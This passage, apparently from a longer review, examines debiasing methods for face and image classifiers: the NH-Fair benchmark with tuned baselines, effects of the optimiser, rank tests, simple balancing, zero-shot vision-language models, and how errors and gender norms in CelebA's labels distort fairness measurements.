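Some baseline results also differ greatly between experiments. LfF has an in-distribution accuracy of 62.2% here and 95.1% in the results of Kappiyath and colleagues. A variant called LfF+BE has 38.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so beating it is weak evidence for a new method. The most useful comparison within this experiment is with DFA, which has the highest worst-group accuracy of the baselines at 53.8%. BiasEdit beats DFA by 9.7 points and ERM by 16.5. These margins can't be used to rank BiasEdit against Sebra, because no experiment has trained both under the same conditions.

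### A benchmark with tuned baselines

Tan and colleagues designed their February 2026 benchmark, NH-Fair, to avoid such problems. They compared ERM with thirteen other methods. For each method on each dataset, they searched 100 to 200 combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the optimiser (SGD or Adam), which is the rule that uses the training loss to update the network. All methods started from the same pretrained ResNet-18, and the final results are averages over five runs. The project used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

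The benchmark has seven datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Women and men |
| UTKFace | Gender | White and non-white people |
| FairFace | Race, in seven categories | Women and men |
| Facet | Whether a face is visible | Women and men |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesions | Younger and older patients |
| Fitz17k | Malignant skin conditions | Lighter and darker skin |
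| Waterbirds | Land or water bird | Land and water backgrounds |

Tan and colleagues report accuracy on five of them and AUC on the two medical ones. Worst-group accuracy here means the lower of two groups' accuracies, for example women's and men's, not the lowest among the four combinations of gender and target.

They selected the ERM network by its distance from an ideal point, at which each group has the highest accuracy that any ERM network achieved for it. If a₁ and a₂ are a network's accuracies on the two groups and a₁* and a₂* are the best values, the distance is:

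d = √((a₁* − a₁)² + (a₂* − a₂)²)

This favours networks that perform well on both groups. For every other method, they looked for networks that were at least as accurate as this ERM network on both groups, in line with the no-harm criterion, and chose the one with the smallest gap. If none existed, they accepted lower accuracy for the better-served group, and if that also failed, for both groups.

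### The results for wavy hair

The table shows ERM and seven of the other methods on CelebA. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in points. The equalized odds gap is the mean of the differences between women and men in the two classes, not the larger of the two:

| Method | Accuracy | Worse-served gender | Better-served gender | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.6 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
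| RandAugment | 86.7 | 83.9 | 90.7 | 6.8 | 18.3 |
| DFR | 86.6 | 83.8 | 90.5 | 6.7 | 18.2 |
| Resampling | 86.4 | 83.4 | 90.4 | 7.0 | 18.2 |
| Bias Mimicking | 85.9 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 7.4 | 21.2 |
| Group DRO | 86.1 | 83.5 | 89.8 | 6.3 | 21.3 |
| GapReg | 85.6 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| MCDP | 80.3 | 77.1 | 84.7 | 7.5 | 10.4 |

The gender with the lower accuracy must be women. ERM's overall accuracy equals the weighted mean of 83.8% and 90.5% only if the lower-accuracy group makes up about 58% of the images, which is the share of women in CelebA.

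Group DRO and GapReg have smaller accuracy gaps than ERM, but they are less accurate than ERM for both women and men. Only RandAugment and DFR improve on ERM's accuracy for the worse-served gender, by 0.13 and 0.02 points respectively. Tan and colleagues split the images at random instead of using the official split, so photographs of the same celebrity can appear in both the training and test sets. This probably makes the task somewhat easier for all methods.

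The choice of optimiser matters more than most of the methods. ERM's accuracy gap is 6.8 points with SGD and 7.9 with Adam. Group DRO appears to narrow the gap by 1.6 points when compared with the Adam baseline, but by less than half a point when compared with the SGD baseline. On Fitz17k, though, Adam gave the smaller gap. Fixing one optimiser for all methods and datasets, as many papers do, can therefore favour a method for reasons unrelated to fairness.

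The optimiser was the largest source of variation in results in 23 of the 35 pairings of the seven datasets with the five measures, more often than batch size or network depth. Pretraining usually raised accuracy but did not consistently narrow the gaps. Tan and colleagues conclude that researchers with limited computing time should first tune the optimiser and its learning rate.

Even their ERM baseline could be stronger. In a separate experiment on Fitz17k, ERM with AdamW, a variant of Adam not included in the main search, reached an AUC of 91.4, compared with 89.7 in the main results. The higher score is slightly above RandAugment's 91.3, although RandAugment might also improve with AdamW.

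### Rank tests and validation verdicts

To compare methods across datasets, Tan and colleagues ranked them on each dataset and averaged the ranks. The Friedman test checks whether these averages differ more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test then determines how far apart two methods' average ranks must be before the difference counts as significant. For k methods and N datasets, this critical difference is:

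CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

The factor q depends on the number of methods and the significance level. The tests compared thirteen methods, ERM and twelve others. They excluded OxonFair because it can't handle FairFace's seven categories. At the usual 5% level, q is about 3.31 for thirteen methods, so with seven datasets the critical difference is about 6.9. The average ranks of two methods would therefore have to differ by almost seven places, out of a possible twelve, for the difference to be significant.

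The tests support the conclusion that many debiasing methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ERM network. With so few datasets, only very large and consistent differences could be statistically significant, so the tests don't show that these methods are equally good.

Results on the validation images were also a poor guide to results on the test images. For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues recorded whether the selected network helped both groups, only the worse-served one, only the better-served one or neither. The validation and test images gave the same answer in 49 of 90 cases, or 54%. One reason is that the selected network was the best of up to 200 on the validation images, and probably owed part of its advantage there to chance.

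DFR is the clearest example. It passed the no-harm test on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced images, which usually come from the validation data. If they did here, the validation result was based partly on images that DFR had already trained on.

The selection rule can also change the gap without any change in training. When Tan and colleagues chose Group DRO's settings on Fitz17k by overall AUC, the gap was 3.6 points. When they used their no-harm rule instead, the gap was 1.9 points and overall AUC was 0.3 points lower. On HAM10000, switching rules in the same way widened the gap from 4.3 to 5.0 points.

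### Simple balancing

A new method should also beat simple balancing, which changes only how often each image appears in training. Tan and colleagues tested two versions. Resampling draws more images from small groups or fewer from large ones. Bias Mimicking gives each class the same mix of women and men, which removes the correlation between gender and the target.

Bias Mimicking improved both overall performance and the worse-served group on four of the seven datasets: UTKFace, HAM10000, Fitz17k and Waterbirds. Resampling did so on two, Fitz17k and Waterbirds. Neither helped on CelebA. Resampling took about as long to train as ERM. LAFTR, which trains a second network to detect the sensitive attribute, took over 50% longer than ERM on CelebA and was slightly less accurate.

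Balancing is harder in the smiling task because the data are strongly skewed. To match the proportion of women in the smiling class, Bias Mimicking would keep all 200 non-smiling women but discard all but about eleven of the 3,800 non-smiling men. Resampling all eight groups equally would show the network each of the ten smiling old men about 360 times as often as each smiling young woman. The network could memorise those ten faces, so balancing would need the same careful regularisation as Group DRO. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Kappiyath and colleagues include a tuned resampling baseline, which would show how much of a new method's gain balanced sampling could not achieve alone.

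### Large vision-language models

Tan and colleagues also tested models that had learned from large collections of images and text. These models received no training on the benchmark tasks. CLIP and BLIP-2 compared each photograph with short descriptions of the possible answers, while the others answered a written question, such as whether the person has wavy hair. The results for CelebA are:

| Model | Accuracy | Worse-served gender | Accuracy gap | Equalized odds gap |
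|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, for comparison | 86.6 | 83.8 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
| CLIP | 74.1 | 67.4 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.4 | 36.8 | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8 | 32.7 | 20.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8 | 66.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7 | 80.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 |

The least accurate model, LLaVA, has the smallest equalized odds gap. Qwen and Gemma have smaller accuracy gaps than ERM but are less accurate for both genders. About 68% of CelebA's faces lack the wavy-hair label, so always answering "no" would be roughly as accurate as Qwen.

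The models did better on other tasks. On UTKFace, all four that answered written questions predicted gender with about 97% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ERM, and Gemma narrowed the gap between white and non-white people from 2.3 to 0.9 points. On Waterbirds, Qwen was 6.8 points more accurate than ERM and had a smaller gap. The models date from 2021 to 2025, so these results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

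Larger models were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. Averaged over five datasets, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 68.2% with 7 billion parameters to 70.8% with 34 billion, while its accuracy gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Gemma's gap fell from 10.5 points with 4 billion parameters to 2.1 with 12 billion, then rose to 3.2 with 27 billion. Differences between model families were often larger than those between sizes.

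For these models, the wording of the question is another setting to tune. Tan and colleagues tried three wordings and found broadly similar results apart from a few extreme cases. In one of those cases, Gemma 3 12B's gap on CelebA was 1.8 points with the original question, 3.9 with one paraphrase and 23.6 with another. The last wording also gave the highest accuracy, 74.8%, so a researcher who chose the question by accuracy alone would have picked the one with the largest gap.

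### Where debiasing methods do help

The benchmark contains evidence in favour of some methods. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to training images, had higher overall accuracy or AUC than ERM and passed the no-harm test on all seven datasets. It needs no group labels. Tan and colleagues say that it consistently improves parity, but its gap in accuracy or AUC is larger than ERM's on five of the seven datasets. It is better described as tending to help both groups than as narrowing the gap between them.

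GapReg, which penalises group differences during training, reduced the equalized odds gap on wavy hair from 18.1 to 6.1 points. Overall accuracy fell by one point, and accuracy for the worse-served gender fell by 0.6 points. GapReg fails the no-harm test, but a user who cares most about equal error rates in each class might reasonably accept the lower accuracy. On Waterbirds, DFR raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.8% and accuracy on the worse background from 84.2% to 89.1%.

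Tuning does not remove Group DRO's advantage on blond hair either. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, Group DRO was still 41 points ahead of ERM in worst-group accuracy. The wavy-hair and blond-hair experiments both use CelebA but define groups differently. A large gain for blond men barely changes the accuracy on all men, because so few men are blond. NH-Fair's small differences between methods are therefore compatible with large gains for rare combinations of gender and target, which its worst-group measure can't show.

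## What CelebA's labels and an artificial skew allow one to conclude

Careful tuning helps show which method does better on a benchmark, but it doesn't show what the benchmark measures. Hu and colleagues found ERM's 41-point gender gap for smiling after selecting training images with a 95% skew. The gap also depends on the labels, because accuracy on CelebA means agreement with the annotators' labels for "Smiling", "Male" and "Young".

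### Smiling without the added skew

Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18, the type of network that Hu and colleagues used, on CelebA's official training images without adding a skew. They give these counts for the official test set:

| | Women | Men | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 6,892 | 3,094 | 7,497 | 2,489 |
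| Not smiling | 5,354 | 4,620 | 7,616 | 2,358 |

Women make up 69% of the smiling faces and 54% of the non-smiling faces. The rule "women smile, men do not" is right for only 58% of these images, compared with 95% of the skewed training images. Young people make up 75% of the smiling faces and 76% of the non-smiling faces, so age is almost no help in predicting smiling.

The table shows the accuracy of their ordinary network next to a later result on the same task from *Balancing the Scales*, whose network tries to remove gender and age from its internal representation of a face. Each figure, in per cent, is the mean of the accuracies on smiling and non-smiling faces:

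| Group | Ordinary network, 2020 | Later network, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Women | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Men | 91.8 | 93.4 |
| Young | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| Old | 91.6 | 92.5 |
| Young women | 93.7 | 94.9 |
| Old women | 92.1 | 93.3 |
| Young men | 92.5 | 93.7 |
| Old men | 90.7 | 92.1 |

The ordinary network was 1.7 points less accurate on men than on women and 1.8 points less accurate on old people than on young ones. Comparing women with men can miss a gender shortcut, as explained earlier, so these differences are not directly comparable with the 41 points. But Xu and colleagues also report 92.1% accuracy on smiling faces and 93.9% on the others. Together with the counts, this is enough to calculate the accuracy for each combination of gender and smiling:

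| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 93.3% | 89.5% |
| Not smiling | 93.7% | 94.1% |

The gender-aligned groups, smiling women and non-smiling men, have a mean accuracy of 93.7%, and the gender-conflicting groups average 91.6%. The gender gap is therefore about two points, though rounding in the published figures could change it by a little over one point.

Training set size, as well as the skew, may explain part of the difference between 2 points and 41. Xu and colleagues used 162,770 training images, while Hu and colleagues used only 8,000, and a network with fewer examples may rely more on easy cues. Training a network on 8,000 images without the added skew would separate the effect of the skew from that of the smaller training set.

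Xu and colleagues also tested two debiasing methods. The first gives the network the gender and age labels as extra input, and the second trains it to produce features that do not reveal them. The difference between women and men was 1.6 points with the first and 1.8 with the second, so neither method changed it much. The second method did help on RAF-DB, a smaller dataset with seven facial expressions and very uneven groups, where it raised the ratio of the lowest to the highest accuracy among combinations of gender and race from 77% to 83%.

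The later network is more accurate for every group, but the difference between young and old is still 1.8 points. *Balancing the Scales* reports that the ratio of the two accuracies improved from 98.1% to 98.9%, but the accuracies it lists for the later network give 98.1%. The paper's figure of 39,920 images most likely counts the 19,960 ordinary test images twice. It equals the sum of all eight numbers in the table of counts, which includes each image once by gender and once by age.

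Small differences in accuracy don't prove that age doesn't affect a network's predictions. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Denton and colleagues used a generative model to alter faces along a direction associated with the "Young" label. After the alteration, the prediction of a smile classifier trained on CelebA changed from "smiling" to "not smiling" for 7% of the images.

### Why researchers add a skew

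An artificial skew lets researchers isolate one cause and control its strength. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with Waterbirds in *Attention IoU*. They varied the share of training birds on a matching background from 50% to 100%, trained 20 networks at each level and tested all of them on balanced images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% as the share rose. Little besides the correlation changed, so the correlation must account for most of the fall. CelebA as released doesn't allow this comparison because each correlation in it has only one strength.

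Serianni and colleagues also varied correlations in CelebA itself. They used attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, and measured how much the map for a hair attribute overlapped with the map for "Male". Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The score was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair.

Serianni and colleagues then selected training images so that the correlation between each hair attribute and "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1, keeping the number of images the same. As the correlation weakened, the overlap shrank for wavy hair but hardly changed for blond hair. They infer that something CelebA doesn't label may connect blond hair with gender. Hair length is one candidate, since earlier work had identified it as a hidden bias in the dataset. Controlling the correlation between two labels therefore doesn't control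 every cue associated with it.

This evidence is indirect, because an attention map shows which part of an image a network attends to but not which features it uses there. The maps for eyeglasses and "Male" overlap by 0.86 because both networks attend to the eyes, even though the two labels are only weakly correlated. Serianni and colleagues also suggest that rebalancing the data may not help much with blond hair. But when Sagawa and colleagues sampled equally from each group, worst-group accuracy on that task rose greatly.

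The main objection to the smiling protocol is the strength of its skew, which is 95% in both classes and on two attributes at once. The correlation between smiling and being labelled female is 0.16 in the official test set but about 0.90 in the skewed training set, higher than CelebA's correlation between wearing lipstick and gender. Blond hair has a similar skew in only one class. About 94% of the blond people in the training images are women, but so are about half of the people without blond hair, so the overall correlation is only 0.31.

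Methods developed for such a strong bias may be a poor choice for a mild one. Echoes lost 6.5 points of average group accuracy while narrowing the gender gap by 34 points. On the official data, a method could gain only about two points, so the same loss would not be worthwhile. Echoes might lose less accuracy at a milder skew, and researchers could test this by training every method at several skew ratios, such as 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. Results at 95% alone show how a method performs under extreme bias but don't establish how often smile detectors fail in practice.

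### How reliable the target labels are

*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) describes a careful manual review of 100 random images that found 15 mislabelled. These figures don't give the error rate of any single attribute. With forty labels per image, an average error rate of 1% per label would put a mistake in a third of the images if errors were independent.

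Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, examined each attribute separately. In one experiment, two annotators labelled the same 1,000 random images without seeing each other's answers. In another, the researchers found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph of a face, sometimes with different edits, and checked whether CelebA's labels matched. *MAAD-Face* (2020) reports a different check, in which three people judged 50 images with and 50 without each attribute. The table gives the results in per cent:

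| Attribute | Two annotators disagreed | Duplicates had different labels | Evaluators confirmed CelebA's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 14.1 | 3.9 | 94 |
| Narrow Eyes | 39.4 | 5.5 | 86 |
| Arched Eyebrows | 40.6 | 8.5 | 89 |
| Male | 2.3 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Young | 16.9 | 3.7 | 75 |

The two annotators can disagree without either being wrong, since there is no exact definition of how narrow an eye must be to count as narrow. But whenever they disagree, a classifier must contradict one of them, so its average accuracy against both can be at most 100% minus half their rate of disagreement. This limit is about 93% for smiling and 80% for narrow eyes and arched eyebrows. It applies to these two annotators, not to CelebA's own labels, which are more consistent with each other.

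The low rate of disagreement between duplicates makes the narrow-eyes label look more consistent than it is. Only 12% of the faces in the duplicate pairs have this label, so most pairs agree because neither image has it. Of the 1,200 images labelled as having narrow eyes, 280 (23%) have a duplicate without the label. The figure is 13% for arched eyebrows and 4% for smiling. This matters for Hu and colleagues' test set because half of its images have the target label.

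Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked through examples of each attribute and judged the labels for smiling and narrow eyes reasonably consistent. The experiment with two independent annotators is stronger evidence about narrow eyes. Ramaswamy and colleagues also list six attributes for which they often could not tell positive from negative examples. One is wavy hair, which Tan and colleagues used as the target in their CelebA experiment. The two annotators disagreed about wavy hair on 30% of the images.

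Unreliable test labels can explain only part of the poor results for eyes and eyebrows. Judging by the *MAAD-Face* check, a person who answered like its evaluators would score about 86% on narrow eyes and 89% on arched eyebrows, compared with 62% and 58% for Echoes. Samples of 100 images give only rough estimates, but the difference is large. Unreliable training labels may also make these attributes harder to learn.

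### When a classifier learns the mistakes

Wu and colleagues also estimated error rates for the twelve attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. Smiling, narrow eyes and arched eyebrows did not qualify. For "Mouth Slightly Open", 1.6% of the positive labels were wrong, but so were 20.9% of the negative ones. The researchers then corrected this attribute for the whole dataset, partly by hand and partly with classifiers, and trained networks on both versions. A ResNet-50 had these accuracies:

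| | Tested on original labels | Tested on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original labels | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 85.9% | 95.3% |

The network trained on corrected labels classifies mouths more accurately, but it scores eight points lower on the original test labels. The original labels evidently contain systematic mistakes that a network can learn. A debiasing method could therefore lose measured accuracy on CelebA because it no longer reproduces the annotators' mistakes.

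Such mistakes can also be more common in some groups than in others. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used the corrected labels and found that errors in the mouth label correlate with smiling, high cheekbones and blurred images. If errors in a target label correlate with gender or age, they directly affect the fairness measures.

### How wrong labels create a gap

Suppose a classifier recognises every smile correctly. The balanced test set contains 250 images labelled as smiling men, but 25 of these men are not actually smiling. All other labels are right. The classifier correctly answers "not smiling" for the 25 men, and the test counts these answers as errors:

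| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100% | 90% |
| Not smiling | 100% | 100% |

A classifier that is always right can score at most 90% on the smiling men. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over young and old men, they alone produce a gender gap, an accuracy parity gap and a demographic parity gap of 5 points each, and an equalized odds gap of 10 points.

For an imperfect classifier, let t be its true accuracy on a group and e the share of wrong labels. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the label errors, then:

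measured accuracy = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e

The second term accounts for wrong predictions that match wrong labels and are therefore scored as correct. With 10% wrong labels (e = 0.1), a true accuracy of 80% appears as 74%, and a true accuracy of 36% appears as about 39%. Differences between classifiers on this group are multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a 20-point lead appears as 16 points.

Wrong labels can also hide a gap. If annotators tend to overlook faint smiles on men, a network trained on their labels may learn to classify those faces as not smiling. Its predictions could then match the test labels perfectly for both women and men while missing real smiles only in men.

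The published error rates cover each attribute as a whole, not women and men separately, so they can't show how much of a particular gap comes from the labels. They do give a rough upper limit on the gap that label errors could create for a classifier that is always right. The *MAAD-Face* evaluators rejected 6% of the smiling labels. If all the errors in a balanced test set were in the gender-conflicting half, 12% of the labels there would be wrong, which would create a gender gap of 12 points. Label errors alone could therefore produce gaps as large as the 7.3 points of Echoes or the two points calculated for the official data, but 12 points is far below ERM's 41.

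### What "Male" and "Young" record

Like Park and He, Ramaswamy and colleagues treat "Male" as a record of perceived gender, but they note that CelebA does not make clear whether the label refers to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. Annotators apply the label very consistently, as the table above shows, but this only means they agree about appearance. The label also has two values, so researchers cannot use it to measure how a classifier performs on non-binary people.

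The age label is less reliable than the gender label. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) warns that CelebA's gender and age labels are often wrong, and the other studies support this much more clearly for age than for gender. The evaluators in the *MAAD-Face* check agreed with only 26 of 50 "Young" labels, but with 49 of 50 "not young" labels. CelebA's annotators apparently used "Young" for many people whom others would call middle-aged.

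The meaning of "Young" also seems to depend on gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues show examples of men with the "Young" label who look older than women without it. Suppose annotators stop labeling women "Young" at 35 and men at 45, and a classifier is equally accurate on women and men of the same age but less accurate on everyone over 40. Its accuracy will be lower on "Young" men than on "Young" women, because only the men's group includes people over 40. Part of a measured interaction between gender and age could therefore come from the labels.

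### Target labels that reflect gender norms

The target labels can have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that how annotators label "Arched Eyebrows" and "Attractive" seems to depend on perceived gender. If so, a classifier can be equally accurate for women and men on "Arched Eyebrows" and still give different answers for the same eyebrows.

Park and He studied "Attractive" in detail. They sorted CelebA's other attributes into seven clusters that tend to occur together and assigned each image to the cluster it matched best. One large cluster combines youth with make-up, jewellery and smiling. Another combines signs of age with facial hair, a larger body size and neckties. The table shows the share of images labelled attractive, as estimated by their regression model:

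| Cluster | Faces labelled female | Faces labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, make-up, jewellery, smiling | 74.7% | 28.4% |
| Age, facial hair, body size, neckties | 5.9% | 9.9% |

Annotators called women attractive more often than men in six of the seven clusters. However, women's odds of receiving the label were about 98% lower in the second cluster than in the first, while men's were 72% lower. Park and He interpret this as evidence of a double standard, in which a woman's attractiveness depends more on looking young and feminine. They don't claim to have shown that annotators would judge otherwise identical faces differently. The second cluster contains few women, and images in the same cluster can differ in many ways.

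Measuring a fairness gap cannot reveal such a standard. A classifier that reproduced every "Attractive" label would be 100% accurate in all groups, and so have no gender gap in accuracy, while repeating all of the annotators' judgements. Smiling is a less subjective target, but Xu and colleagues also found ambiguous cases when they inspected some of their results. They suggest rating expressions on a continuous scale instead of assigning each face to one of two classes.

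### Claims about people, and datasets with other labels

The smiling results support claims about how often a network agrees with CelebA's labels on images that follow or break a chosen pattern. They do not show how well smile detectors work for women and men in general, or how accuracy changes with actual age. CelebA contains published photographs of celebrities, and Park and He point out that selection, styling and photographic conventions limit how far results from it apply to other people. A gap in agreement also does not show that anyone was harmed, because harm would depend on how a product uses the classifier's output.

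Other datasets remove some of these limits. FACET, which is part of Tan and colleagues' benchmark, has annotations of perceived skin tone as well as perceived age group and gender presentation, so researchers can use it to look for gaps by skin tone. CelebA has no suitable label for this, because "Pale Skin" is not a validated measure of skin tone, and Wu's two annotators disagreed about it on 24% of the images. However, Tan and colleagues compared only women and men on FACET.

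*Face4FairShifts* (2025) improves the labelling procedure. At least three of its 66 trained annotators labelled each image, and the majority vote set the label. A separate team checked random samples. If each of three annotators independently mislabelled 10% of the images, the majority would be wrong on 2.8%. The labels include race and smiling as well as gender and age, so researchers could run a smiling experiment on this dataset with race as an additional bias attribute.

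A majority vote doesn't correct a tendency that most annotators share, such as calling men young until a later age than women. The resulting labels still describe how people look to others. To compare people by actual age or self-described gender, researchers would need that information from the people in the photographs or from reliable records.
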